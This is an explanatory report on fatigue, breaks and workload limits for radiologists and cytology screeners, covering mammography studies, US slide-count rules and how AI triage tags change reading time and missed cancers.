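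Night work can also make reading slower. AuntMinnie's *Night shifts take a toll on radiologist performance* (2018) describes a test of 12 radiologists and residents at the end of a normal nine-hour day and again after an overnight shift. After the night shift, they took 45% longer per case and were less accurate, scoring 0.806 against 0.926, according to Taylor-Phillips and Stinton. The test had few readers and only 20 X-rays, but it suggests that a daytime time budget may be too short at night. At that rate, a case that takes 6 minutes by day would take 8.7 minutes.

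The number of nights in a row may matter too. Patient Safety Solutions cites research on shift workers outside healthcare, in which the risk of an incident was 6% higher on the second successive night than on the first, 17% higher on the third and 36% higher on the fourth. For successive day shifts, the increases were 2%, 7% and 17%. Nobody has shown that these figures apply to missed findings, but they are a reason to prefer short runs of nights.

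### From radar watches to break rules

Rules on breaks date back to the Second World War, when radar operators detected fewer submarines after about 30 minutes on watch and fewer aircraft after about 45. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem by having Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report the rare occasions when it jumped two steps instead of one. They detected fewer jumps after half an hour, and he recommended half-hour limits for work that needs constant vigilance.

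Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer*, trace later break rules to this research. European airport security rules call for a break from X-ray images every 20 to 30 minutes, and British guidance for cervical screening called for one every 10 to 15. The researchers searched a medical database and counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement, but they knew of only four that had measured it in real work. One was the wartime radar report, which did not give the number of operators. A later study mixed simulated aircraft into the live displays of 16 radar operators and found no decrement.

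### Two readers in opposite orders

The first large test in medicine was a trial in the English breast screening programme, where two readers examine each woman's mammograms. If both readers become less alert towards the end of a batch, neither is fully alert for the last women in it. Reversing the order for one reader would give every woman at least one reasonably fresh reader.

Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested the effect of reading order at 46 centres with 1,194,147 women. For each batch, software randomly assigned the two readers to use the same order or opposite orders.

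| | Same order | Opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer detected | 0.87% | 0.88% |
| Women recalled | 4.17% | 4.14% |
| Women on whom the readers disagreed | 3.48% | 3.43% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The confidence interval rules out the gain the researchers had hoped for, which was one extra cancer detected per 2,000 women. The result was the same at the 16 centres that hid the first reader's decision from the second.

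A typical batch had 35 women, and reading 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes. The trial is therefore good evidence that detection does not fall much in the first half hour, but weaker evidence about sessions that last hours.

### Two hundred mammograms without a break

Many readers went straight from one batch to the next, which let Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues study longer sessions. They analysed first readings of 1,069,566 women's mammograms by 360 readers, and counted how many cases each reader had examined since their last break. They defined a break as at least 20 minutes without entering a decision. The table gives the values from their statistical model.

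| Case since the last break | Recall rate | Cancers detected per 1,000 women | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 7.1 | 73.7 s |
| 20th | 4.24% | 7.0 | 64.4 s |
| 100th | 3.69% | 6.8 | 60.6 s |
| 200th | 3.24% | 6.4 | 55.1 s |

Readers became a quarter faster and recalled 30% fewer women, with no significant change in cancer detection. Sensitivity did not change significantly either, even when the researchers counted as misses any cancers that appeared within three years of a clear result. Most readers took more than two hours to read 200 cases.

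The researchers ruled out several other explanations for the pattern. It was the same for batches in reverse order, so it did not arise because women early in a session were easier to recall. It also appeared when the researchers compared only sessions above a given length, so it did not arise because fast readers with low recall rates chose longer sessions. It did not depend on readers who set difficult cases aside for later. Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012), in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, had already found that seven readers at one English centre recalled more women in the first ten cases after a break.

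The change in cancer detection was not statistically significant, but a decline is still possible. The model's best estimate is that readers detected 9% fewer cancers at the 200th case than at the start, with a confidence interval from about 20% fewer to 3% more. The estimate depends on how long a pause must be to count as a break. When the researchers used 10 minutes instead of 20, detection rose slightly over the session.

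### A small fall in Norway

Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance whether they read short or long batches*, examined 2,937,312 readings from the Norwegian screening programme. Over the first 100 cases in a batch, detected cancers fell by a statistically significant 0.2 per 1,000 readings (5%), and false alarms fell by 10 per 1,000 (19%).

The English and Norwegian studies have nearly the same estimates, though people often cite them as opposites. In the English model, detected cancers also fall by 5% over the first 100 cases, and recalls fall by 21%. The Norwegian study had almost three times as many readings, so it could detect a smaller change. But it did not include interval cancers, according to Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, so it could not measure sensitivity as fully as the English study.

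We can use the English figures to estimate the effects of more frequent breaks. Suppose a reader examines 1,000 women in 25 sessions of 40 instead of five sessions of 200. On the model's best estimates, she would detect about 0.27 more cancers, or one more for every 3,700 women, and recall about 5 more women, or about 20 for each extra cancer. The 20 additional breaks and the slower reading would take about 8 hours, or 30 hours per extra cancer. The true gain could be twice as large, or zero, and a second reader would catch some of these cancers anyway.

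Some screening services would accept that trade-off. The Norwegian researchers suggested batches of 60 to 70 mammograms, while the English researchers recommended letting readers read up to 200 if they wish. The choice depends largely on how a service weighs a missed cancer against false alarms and reading time.

Scans with more images may need shorter sessions. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* found that readers in an online training study tended to raise fewer false alarms but miss more cancers as batches grew. Overall accuracy tended to fall beyond 50 scans.

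### A higher threshold for recall

The English readers apparently became more reluctant to recall women, a change that psychologists call a shift in decision threshold. They did not seem to lose any of their ability to tell cancer from normal tissue, as a tired reader might.

If a reader becomes less willing to recall women during a session, the number of extra cancers she misses depends on how suspicious a shadow had to be for her to recall a woman at the start. A reader who starts by recalling women for even the faintest shadows can stop doing so later and miss very few cancers, but the same change will lead to more missed cancers if she starts by recalling only women with fairly suspicious shadows.

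Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues think that readers also lower a second threshold, the point at which they stop searching, which would explain why they speed up. In Norway, faster reading accounted for only 17% of the fall in detected cancers. The English researchers suggest that the change in threshold reduced cancer detection more in Norway because readers there started from a different threshold, but the estimates are so similar that there may be no difference to explain.

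A break partly reverses the fall in recall rate during a shift. Readers started at a recall rate of about 5% after a night away from the screen and 4.7% after breaks of 20 minutes or more. Breaks might therefore seem to make readers worse to a manager who tracks only the recall rate, and better to one who tracks only detected cancers.

### Longer sessions for baggage screeners

Airports can test breaks more easily than hospitals because they routinely insert images of fake weapons and explosives into the stream of real bags. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues describe a four-month field study in which Buser and colleagues tested breaks among 22 screeners at an international airport. One group worked in the usual 20-minute sessions. The other could work for up to 60 minutes or stop earlier.

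Both groups detected a similar share of the fake threats. Screeners said they felt more engaged when they could decide when to stop. Detection fell over time when images arrived at a high rate, but there was little sign of this at low and medium rates.

With 22 screeners, the study could have missed a moderate difference between the groups. The result still suggests that a 20-minute limit is unnecessarily strict for screeners who control their pace and have a manageable flow of bags. Managers would be most tempted to introduce longer sessions at busy checkpoints, but the result does not support doing so there.

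### Why laboratory results differ

The most important difference between Mackworth's clock and a mammogram is probably that an observer whose attention wanders for a second misses the clock's double jump for good, while a radiologist can look at the image again. She can also take a break when she needs one. Baggage screening falls between the two, because a screener can stop the belt but has a queue of passengers waiting.

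People also behave differently in experiments, where missing a fake cancer harms nobody. Screening readers have patients to worry about and colleagues who audit their results. Cancers are far more common in most experiments than in screening.

Radiologists do seem to get worse over a session in some laboratory tests. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2015), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, reanalysed several such experiments to study this drop. But one of them was Krupinski's fracture test, which always presented the 30 easier cases before the 30 harder ones. A fall in accuracy during that session could come from the cases instead of the reader. (The comparison before and after work does not have this problem, because the readers saw the same cases both times.)

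Mackworth's half-hour limit for radar operators remains a reasonable precaution for inspectors on a moving line, who cannot stop it or look at an item twice. Experiments on attention have usually found that breaks reduce the vigilance decrement, whether people choose them or not.

### Setting hours and breaks

About ten hours is a sensible provisional limit for overnight reading. The evidence for it is mainly 23 discrepancies at one hospital, so a department should calculate its own error rate for each two-hour block before it pays for extra cover. Where shifts have to be longer, the last hours are a good time for work other than first readings of CT scans.

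A department that can check only some night reports should start with those from the second half of the night. At the Mayo Clinic's rates, a second reader would find one error in every 27 of those scans, compared with one in 39 from the first half and one in 50 from the day. The check has to happen soon enough to change the patient's treatment.

Self-paced screeners probably do not need compulsory breaks every 20 or 30 minutes. They should be able to stop when they want, and managers should avoid interrupting them. Applying the 200-mammogram result to CT would be a mistake, because each CT case takes many times longer. Obaro and colleagues advise reading no more than four CT colon scans without a break, but that advice is also untested. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton found that nobody had robustly tested break schedules for radiologists in real work.

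Under any schedule, a manager has to lower the quota to allow for breaks. At 6 minutes per case, a radiologist can read 80 cases in eight hours. If she takes a 10-minute break every hour, she has 400 minutes left, enough for 66 cases. A manager who adds the breaks but still expects 80 cases cuts the time for each case to 5 minutes.

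## Counting machine-assisted cases: the legal limits in cervical screening

US law has capped the number of slides a cervical screener may examine in a day since the 1990s. Machines that select what the screener looks at arrived in 2003, and regulators counted a slide examined that way as half a slide. This is the closest precedent for a manager who brings in AI and must decide how many more cases each person can handle. The evidence suggests that the regulators allowed screeners to examine too many of these slides a day.

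### A limit of 100 slides a day

For a Pap test, a clinician collects cells from a woman's cervix and a laboratory puts them on a glass slide. A screener, or cytotechnologist, moves the slide under a microscope in small steps and looks for cells that are cancerous or might become so. The screener passes suspicious slides to a pathologist, but usually nobody else looks at the ones she calls negative.

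In November 1987, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on women harmed by Pap tests that laboratories had misread. Paxton (2010) reports in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* that some laboratories at the time paid screeners by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day. A screener who reads 200 slides in eight hours has 2.4 minutes for each. Congress responded by passing the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988.

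*Laboratory Requirements*, the federal regulation that carries out the law, limits a screener to 100 slides in 24 hours, including slides for other laboratories. She must spend at least eight hours on that many, an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. If she screens for only four hours, her limit is 50. Because the rule limits average pace as well as the daily total, an inspector told Paxton that a laboratory receiving one slide a year could break it by screening that slide in four minutes.

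The figure of 100 did not come from research. Birdsong (2012) says in *Determining Workload with GYN Cytology Automated Screening Devices* that regulators had no robust data but clearly needed a limit.

Under the regulation, 100 is an absolute maximum, and laboratories may not use it as a target. A supervisor must set a personal limit for each screener and review it at least every six months. To do this, the laboratory re-checks at least 10% of the cases the screener called negative, and the supervisor compares the screener's abnormal calls with his own. The personal limit seems to restrain few people. Robert Bredt, who inspected laboratories for the College of American Pathologists, estimated in 2010 that 95% to 99% of screeners had theirs set at the maximum. He had also never seen a laboratory catch one of its own screeners going over the limit, although he had found such cases himself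 with a calculator.

### Screening 10 or 22 fields

The ThinPrep Imaging System, approved in 2003, scans a slide and selects the 22 small areas, called fields of view, most likely to contain abnormal cells. FocalPoint, a rival system approved in 2008, selects 10. The screener examines these fields through a microscope. If they all look normal, she can call the slide negative without examining the rest. If she sees anything abnormal, she has to examine the whole slide (a full manual review). These systems shorten the search within each case, unlike AI triage in radiology, which sorts whole cases.

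The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved ThinPrep with a limit of 200 slides a day and FocalPoint with a limit of 170. Both figures came from the manufacturers' trials, in which most screeners worked for only part of the day. Tarik Elsheikh, a pathologist who led a professional review of the limits, points out that no screener in the trials reached the high daily rates (Elsheikh 2015). The fastest person in the ThinPrep trial worked at a rate equivalent to 230 slides a day, but she averaged 4.2 hours of screening, so she examined about 121. At the one ThinPrep site where screeners averaged nearly a full day (7.8 hours), the rate was only 109.

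That site may have had slower screeners. But multiplying up from half a day assumes that people work as fast and as accurately in the afternoon as in the morning. CDC's *CLIAC February 2012 Meeting* (2012) records Alberto Gutierrez of the FDA telling the federal advisory committee on laboratories that the agency's studies had found significantly worse performance in the afternoon than in the first four hours of the morning.

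### Half a slide, one slide, one and a half

Laboratories did not know how to combine the new limits with the old one. A screener who looked at the fields and then at the whole slide had arguably examined half a slide, one slide or more than one. In 2010 the FDA settled the matter with a single rule for both systems:

- fields only: 0.5 slides
- full manual review only: 1 slide
- fields followed by a full review: 1.5 slides

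The total may not exceed 100 in a day of at least eight hours. In *Cytology Workload Issues*, Gutierrez (2016) converts the three weights to 2.4, 4.8 and 7.2 minutes. A slide with fields only therefore gets 2.4 minutes, the same time that a quota of 200 slides a day allowed in 1987, though the screener now has much less of the slide to search.

Suppose a screener examines 35 slides by hand, 60 by fields only, and 20 by fields followed by a full review. Her count is 35 + 30 + 30, or 95, which is within the limit. She has examined 115 slides, at an average of 4.2 minutes each.

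If a machine has scanned every slide, each slide counts as 0.5 for the review of its fields of view, and a slide that also needs a full review counts as 1 more. The average weight per slide is then 0.5 plus the share of slides that get a full review, so the number of slides a screener may examine depends heavily on that share.

| Slides that get a full review | Slides allowed in 8 hours | Average time per slide |
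|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 2.4 min |
| 10% | 166 | 2.9 min |
| 20% | 142 | 3.4 min |
| 40% | 111 | 4.3 min |

Screeners spend much of that time on tasks other than looking at cells. Elsheikh estimates that handling and aligning a slide takes 48 seconds, and that checking the patient's details and entering the result takes another 43. At 200 slides a day, a screener has 144 seconds per slide, which leaves 53 seconds for the 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds for each. At 100 slides a day, she would have 197 seconds for the fields. Doubling the number of slides cuts the time for looking at each one by almost three quarters. A manager in any field who plans to halve the time per case should first subtract the time needed for tasks that will take as long as before.

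Some people in the profession objected to the weight of 1.5, arguing that it penalises a screener for finding something and that a full review goes faster once she has a general impression of the slide. A bigger problem may be that it gives a screener who is unsure about a cell a reason to call it normal, because calling it abnormal adds several minutes of work and uses up another slide of her daily limit.

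### Six screeners who sped up

Two studies tested what happens when screeners who use these machines work faster. Elsheikh and colleagues asked three screeners using ThinPrep to work in three phases over eight weeks, first at their usual pace, then as fast as they could without sacrificing quality, and then about 15% faster still. Levi and colleagues repeated the design at another laboratory with three screeners using FocalPoint over six weeks. Elsheikh reports the results of both studies.

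| | ThinPrep, usual pace | ThinPrep, fastest | FocalPoint, usual pace | FocalPoint, fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87 | 118 | 76.7 | 114.1 |
| Slides called abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% | 15.5% | 10.5% |
| Slides with a full review | – | – | 38% | 19% |

The ThinPrep screeners also did fewer full reviews and spent less time on the fields as they sped up. Screeners in both studies missed a larger share of the abnormal slides, and in the FocalPoint study that share rose by 60%, to 6.9%.

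The legal count leaves out much of this change in pace. At their usual pace, the FocalPoint screeners' 76.7 slides would count as about 67 under the FDA's rule. At their fastest, they examined 49% more slides but fully reviewed only half as large a share of them, so the count rose only 17%, to about 79. If they had kept doing full reviews on 38% of slides, the count would have reached the federal limit of 100. The screeners were therefore missing more while their count was still 21 below the limit. Doing fewer full reviews probably caused some of the misses, and it also kept the count down.

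Most of the fall in abnormal calls among the ThinPrep screeners came from the mildest category, atypical cells of uncertain significance, which fell from 67 to 49 per 1,000 slides. The share of women with this result who tested positive for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer, rose from 47.6% to 58.6%. If all the women with this result were tested, atypical calls fell from about 35 to 20 per 1,000 slides among women without the virus, but only from about 32 to 29 among women with it. The screeners had apparently become less willing to call a doubtful cell atypical, much as the English mammogram readers became less willing to recall women. Most of the calls they dropped were in women at low risk, which makes the fall somewhat less alarming, but they also made fewer calls of high-grade changes, the ones most likely to become cancer.

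Six screeners is a very small sample, and the fastest phase always came last, so something else that changed over the weeks could have affected the results. Elsheikh replies that the results agreed across two laboratories and two machines, and that the screeners were good performers. He also says there is no evidence that other screeners would do better at these speeds, though hardly anyone had studied the question.

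Renshaw and Elsheikh also found that the machine's benefit depended on the workload when they compared published studies of ThinPrep with studies of manual screening. Screeners using the machine consistently detected more high-grade changes than they did by hand at 60 to 103 slides a day, but not above 103. A laboratory can apparently use the time the machine saves to find more disease or to process more slides, but if it processes too many, it no longer finds more disease.

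Most misses in these studies happened because the screener did not recognise abnormal cells that the machine had located. Elsheikh reports that in most false negatives, at least one of the fields the machine selected contained abnormal cells.

### An average of 70

In 2011, an American Society of Cytopathology task force chaired by Elsheikh recommended stricter limits for machine-assisted screening. A laboratory's screeners should average no more than 70 slides a day, as the FDA counts them. In an eight-hour day, they should screen for no more than seven hours and have two 15-minute breaks and a half-hour lunch. They should fully review at least 15% of slides or twice the percentage they call abnormal, whichever is higher.

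A limit of 70 counted slides in seven hours allows 6 minutes per counted slide. This gives 3 minutes to a slide on which only the fields are reviewed and 9 minutes to one that also gets a full review. These times are a quarter longer than under the federal limit. If 20% of slides get a full review, a count of 70 allows exactly 100 actual slides a day, the point beyond which the task force thought accuracy suffered.

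The minimum for full reviews is the strongest part of the recommendation, because it stops a laboratory from gaining speed by sending fewer slides for full review. The limit of 70 is less well supported. Neither phased study shows a change at exactly that point, and the FocalPoint screeners' counts of 67 and 79 fit a limit of 75 just as well. The limit also applies to the laboratory's average, so one screener can count 90 if another counts 50.

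The main cytology societies endorsed the proposal. ASCT's *Workload Recommendation On Automated Pap Test Screening* (2012) supported a reduction, possibly to 70, but the society, which represents screeners, wanted a comprehensive study before the government changed the regulation. At the 2012 meeting, some committee members also wanted more data. One said that the discussion had ignored laboratories' need to make a profit. Another objected that nobody had shown any laboratory exceeding the legal limit, but the complaint was that laboratories treated the limit as a target. William Crabtree, who directed a training programme for screeners, told the committee about one who faced dismissal for not reaching her laboratory's upper rate.

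Nobody knew how common this was. The task force had surveyed 31 laboratories with 312 screeners, about 5% of the workforce. In all of the hospital laboratories and 88% of the others, screeners averaged no more than about 120 machine-assisted slides a day. But the large commercial laboratories, which examine most American Pap tests and which Elsheikh said set the highest targets, mostly did not take part in the survey.

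Gary Gill, a cytology consultant, made a different criticism in *Automated Cytology Workload* (2012). He agreed that almost any lower limit would be an improvement but argued that a number alone was not enough, because laboratories measured screening hours differently and poor re-checks made poor screeners look good. Suppose a screener sees 100 abnormal slides and misses 20. If someone re-checks all her negatives but notices only a quarter of the misses, the laboratory will think she missed 5 out of 85, or 6%, when she missed 20%. A personal limit set from those re-checks would be too high. One laboratory that Gill cites re-checked 200,000 Pap tests in three months and found no errors by 33 of its 65 screeners.

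According to CDC, the committee called in its motion for standard criteria for setting personal limits, but did not endorse a new number. It noted that a lower cap might improve quality but could also raise costs and delay results. The federal limit stayed at 100.

In 2016, Gutierrez suggested replacing the fixed weights with personal ones. The machine would start with typical times from a government study of 102 screeners, then adjust the weights every few weeks to match each screener's performance. This would help people for whom 2.4 minutes is too short. But if performance meant speed alone, a screener who began to rush would get lower weights and therefore a higher limit. Any such scheme would also need to measure each screener's misses.

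### The same limit for AI

The FDA cleared the first AI system for reading digital Pap slides in 2024. Hologic's Genius system photographs the whole slide, and its software selects suspicious cells and shows them in a gallery. The software does not rank them, so the screener has to look at them all. In a test the FDA describes, the gallery included abnormal cells every time for each of 30 abnormal slides. That is reassuring, but a test of only 30 slides cannot rule out failure on several per cent of abnormal slides.

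The federal regulation requires laboratories to follow the manufacturer's instructions for such devices. In Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), each gallery review counts as 0.5, so the maximum is again 200 cases a day. A gallery review plus a full review of the glass slide counts as 1.5.

The weights are the same as in 2010, but the new system can allow a screener to examine more cases. With the older machines, any abnormality led to a full review, whereas a screener using Genius can diagnose an abnormal case from the gallery and needs the glass slide only if she is uncertain. In one of Hologic's examples, she examines 186 cases and checks the glass slides for 6 of them, which gives a count of 99. A screener using an older machine and doing full reviews on 20% of slides could examine only 142.

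Hologic supports the limit with data on 12 screeners, whose median time per case ranged from 46 to 148 seconds. Those who took longer did not detect noticeably more abnormal cases. The slowest screener detected 98% of abnormal cases but correctly cleared only 73% of normal ones, while the fastest detected 92% and cleared 94%. Like the comparisons between fast and slow radiologists, these data cannot show what happens when the same person speeds up. About a third of the cases were abnormal, far more than in ordinary screening, and the screeners were not working on the study full time. As in 2003, nobody tested how accurate they would be after 200 cases in a day.

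The system does seem to help reviewers who are not rushing. In the same clinical study, reviewers detected 81.5% of high-grade changes and cancers with the system, compared with 74.0% with a microscope alone. They also raised more false alarms with the system, correctly clearing 94.8% of the other cases instead of 97.2%.

Reported times for a gallery review vary widely between studies. In *Validation of AI-assisted ThinPrep Pap test screening using the Genius Digital Diagnostics*, screeners averaged 3.8 minutes per case with the AI and 7.1 by microscope. The ratio is close to the official weight of one half, but at that speed a screener would finish only 126 AI cases in eight hours. In *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy*, Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues (2025) had two screeners examine 1,500 cases. They averaged 65 seconds with the AI and 133 with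 the older ThinPrep machine, although the FDA's rule gives both the same weight.

In that study, the reviewers agreed with the original diagnosis on 74 of 87 abnormal cases with the AI and 66 with the older machine, a difference that could be due to chance. Their agreement on negative cases fell from 96% to 92%.

The best sign so far that screeners can safely do more with AI comes from routine work at the same Dallas laboratory. Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time*, found that screeners went from 74.5 to 94.7 cases a day after the laboratory adopted Genius. The share of cases with an abnormal result rose from 4.9% to 6.4%, whereas the six screeners in the phased studies had called fewer slides abnormal as they sped up.

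The researchers did not compare the extra abnormal results with biopsies, so some may be false alarms. One of the researchers works for Hologic. The busiest of the eight screeners they followed individually averaged 122.5 cases a day, which would count as about 61 if all were gallery reviews. The Dallas results therefore offer some support for a moderate increase, but none for 200 cases a day.

### New York's lower limit

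States can set stricter limits, and New York's is 80 Pap slides a day. The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) lists the current standard and the changes the department proposed in August 2026. A laboratory director can currently raise the limit to 96 for an experienced and accurate screener who examines only Pap slides. The proposal would raise the limit to 100 for everyone and remove the exception.

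New York counts only the time a screener spends examining slides, not breaks or other duties. The current limit for someone who screens for seven hours is therefore 70 slides, the number the task force recommended as an average. The proposal would raise it to 87. If the state weights slides as the FDA does, that is more than the 79 slides at which the FocalPoint screeners were missing more.

The proposal would keep one safeguard that federal law lacks, which requires laboratories to reassess a screener's personal limit every three months, instead of every six, during her first year on a semi-automated device. More frequent reassessment is sensible in any workplace that introduces AI, because a limit based on a reviewer's accuracy with the old method may not suit the new one.

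## Adjusting for AI triage: what happens to the remaining cases

AI triage in radiology sorts whole cases, unlike the machines in cervical screening, and the resulting groups differ greatly in reading time per case and in how common disease is. In German breast screening, radiologists read mammograms that had a normal tag in about half the time they spent on the others. They may also have missed more of the few cancers in the normal-tagged group, but the numbers are too small to be sure. Trials in Sweden and Spain found that AI triage can detect more cancers with far fewer readings, but neither tested what happens when each reader handles more cases.

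### Two piles of mammograms in Germany

In Germany's screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to call her back. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), known as the PRAIM study, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. The study included 119 radiologists, who could choose for each case between their usual viewing software and a new viewer with AI from the company Vara, which had employees on the research team.

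The AI viewer tagged 57% of cases as normal because the software rated them highly unsuspicious. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first read these cases without help. If she called one normal, an alert showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider. The other cases had no label.

The researchers put a woman in the AI group if at least one of her two readers used the AI viewer. They adjusted for which radiologists had read the case and whether the AI had rated it normal. After adjustment, readers detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the other group, a 17.6% increase (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, not a significant difference.

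The result depends heavily on the adjustment. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, and readers recalled more women in the AI group (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4). More than half of the adjusted increase in detection came from ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these cases would never have harmed the woman.

The table gives reading times and detected cancers in the AI group.

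| Label | Median time | Mean time | Cancers detected per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal tag | 16 s | 39 s | 0.13 |
| No label | 30 s | – | – |
| Safety net | 99 s | – | – |
| All cases without a normal tag | – | 67 s | 15.7 |

A few cases took very long, perhaps because someone interrupted the reader, so the means are much higher than the medians. A time budget has to use the means, since multiplying the mean by the number of cases gives the total hours that readers spend.

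These times do not show that the tag made anyone read faster. The researchers could not measure reading times without AI, and clearly normal mammograms are quick to read anyway. However, the viewer had a separate tab that showed only tagged cases, one after another, so that readers could get through them quickly.

The difference in prevalence is far larger than the difference in time. Readers detected 20 cancers in the 154,891 cases tagged normal, or one in about 7,700, and 1,659 in the other 105,848, or one in 64. The true prevalence in both groups was somewhat higher, because these figures leave out cancers that both readers missed. A radiologist who reads 5,000 women's mammograms a year, the English minimum, would see a detected cancer among the cases tagged normal about once every two and a half years.

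### Cancers under the normal tag

The software rated every case, including those that both radiologists read in their usual viewers. So among the cases it rated normal, we can compare those where at least one reader used the AI viewer with those where neither did. We calculated the rates below from the study's counts.

| Cases the AI rated normal | AI viewer used | AI viewer not used |
|---|---|---|
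| Number of cases | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Went to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Cancers detected | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The detection rate was 45% lower when a reader used the AI viewer. If the "normal" tag caused the whole difference, it led readers to miss about 16 cancers, or one for every 9,600 tagged cases. This could easily happen if a radiologist sees the tag, looks for a few seconds and moves on.

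However, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Readers also chose which viewer to use, and they could see the tag in the worklist before choosing. Some read the tagged cases in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because that software made it easier to share their markings at the consensus conference. A reader who noticed something suspicious in a tagged case could have switched for the same reason. If neither reader then submitted a report from the AI viewer, a cancer in that case would count in the right-hand column, and the tag would look more harmful than it was.

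Other features of the study could make the tag look less harmful than it was. In 59% of the AI group, only one of the two readers used the AI viewer, so the other could still catch what the first missed. Some readers in the right-hand column may also have seen the tag in the worklist, even though they read the case in different software.

Readers sent about the same share of cases to a consensus conference with the AI viewer as without it, and recalled slightly more of the women. This is some evidence that they didn't pass tagged cases without checking them properly. But those recalls led to fewer biopsies and fewer cancer diagnoses, which may be because the two groups contained different numbers of cancers. To find out, the researchers would need to count interval cancers, which they plan to do after two to three years of follow-up.

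The overall rise in detection does not show whether normal tags cause readers to miss cancers, either. Among cases without a normal tag, readers detected 15.7 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 12.5 in the other, a gain large enough to hide a loss of 0.1 per 1,000 among tagged cases. In the AI group, readers detected 204 of the 1,679 cancers after a safety net alert changed their minds. Even if the tag caused 16 misses, the complete system probably found many more cancers than it caused readers to miss. A hospital that buys software with normal tags but no safety net would take on the risk of missed cancers without the benefit of these alerts.

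Readers in the study were also new to the software. As they come to trust the tag, they may spend even less time on tagged cases, so a hospital should not assume that its accuracy in the first months will last.

### People miss more when targets are rare

People searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. This is a reason to expect missed findings among the tagged cases. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools among other objects in cluttered images like those on a baggage scanner. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

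In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

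The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the test session, a false alarm could not lead to a biopsy, so the radiologists had less reason to be cautious about reporting a finding. Still, the result fits the laboratory experiments and suggests that experience does not protect readers from the effect.

People seem to miss rare targets because they want more evidence before they call something a target and because they stop searching sooner. The English mammogram readers apparently changed in both ways during long sessions. Wanting more evidence also reduces false alarms, so part of the effect is a sensible response to rarity. When almost every suspicious shadow is harmless, recalling women for all of them causes a lot of needless worry.

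The prevalence effect predicts that, with AI triage, readers will miss a larger share of the cancers in the tagged pile. It also predicts that if the software removes the tagged cases altogether, readers will miss a smaller share of the remaining cancers but raise more false alarms on healthy women.

The volunteers' miss rate was 14 percentage points lower at 10% prevalence than at 1%. If every tenfold change in prevalence has the same effect, we can roughly estimate the effects of triage. Removing the tagged cases in PRAIM would raise prevalence from 6.4 to 15.7 per 1,000 and cut the miss rate by about 5 points. In a pile of only tagged cases, prevalence is 50 times lower than in the whole list, so the miss rate would rise by about 24 points. The direction of these changes is more reliable than their size, because the estimates come from volunteers looking for tools and few experiments have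 used targets nearly as rare as one in 7,700.

Even a very high miss rate does limited harm in a pile with almost no cancers. Suppose 10,000 tagged cases contain 2 cancers and 10,000 untagged cases contain 200. Missing one extra percentage point of the cancers in the untagged pile would do as much harm as missing every cancer in the tagged one. A manager who has to save time should therefore take it from the tagged cases, and should not use the tag as a reason to speed up the whole list.

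Showing the tagged cases in a separate list, as the German viewer did, probably makes the prevalence effect worse. Mixing them with other cases might help keep readers alert, but they would still see the tag. Nobody seems to have compared the two arrangements.

### When nobody reads the normal cases

Eisemann and colleagues used their data to estimate what would have happened if the software had cleared the tagged cases without anyone reading them. The 20 cancers among those cases would have been missed, but detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower. The estimate assumes that radiologists would have judged the remaining cases exactly as they did before, and the prevalence effect gives some reason to doubt that.

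Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested this approach in a trial of 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain, described in AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. They compared standard double reading with a strategy in which the software's low-risk cases counted as normal without a human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

According to the abstract reproduced by cancer.fr, the AI strategy cut the reading workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000. But recalls rose by 14.8%, whereas the German calculation had predicted a fall of about the same size.

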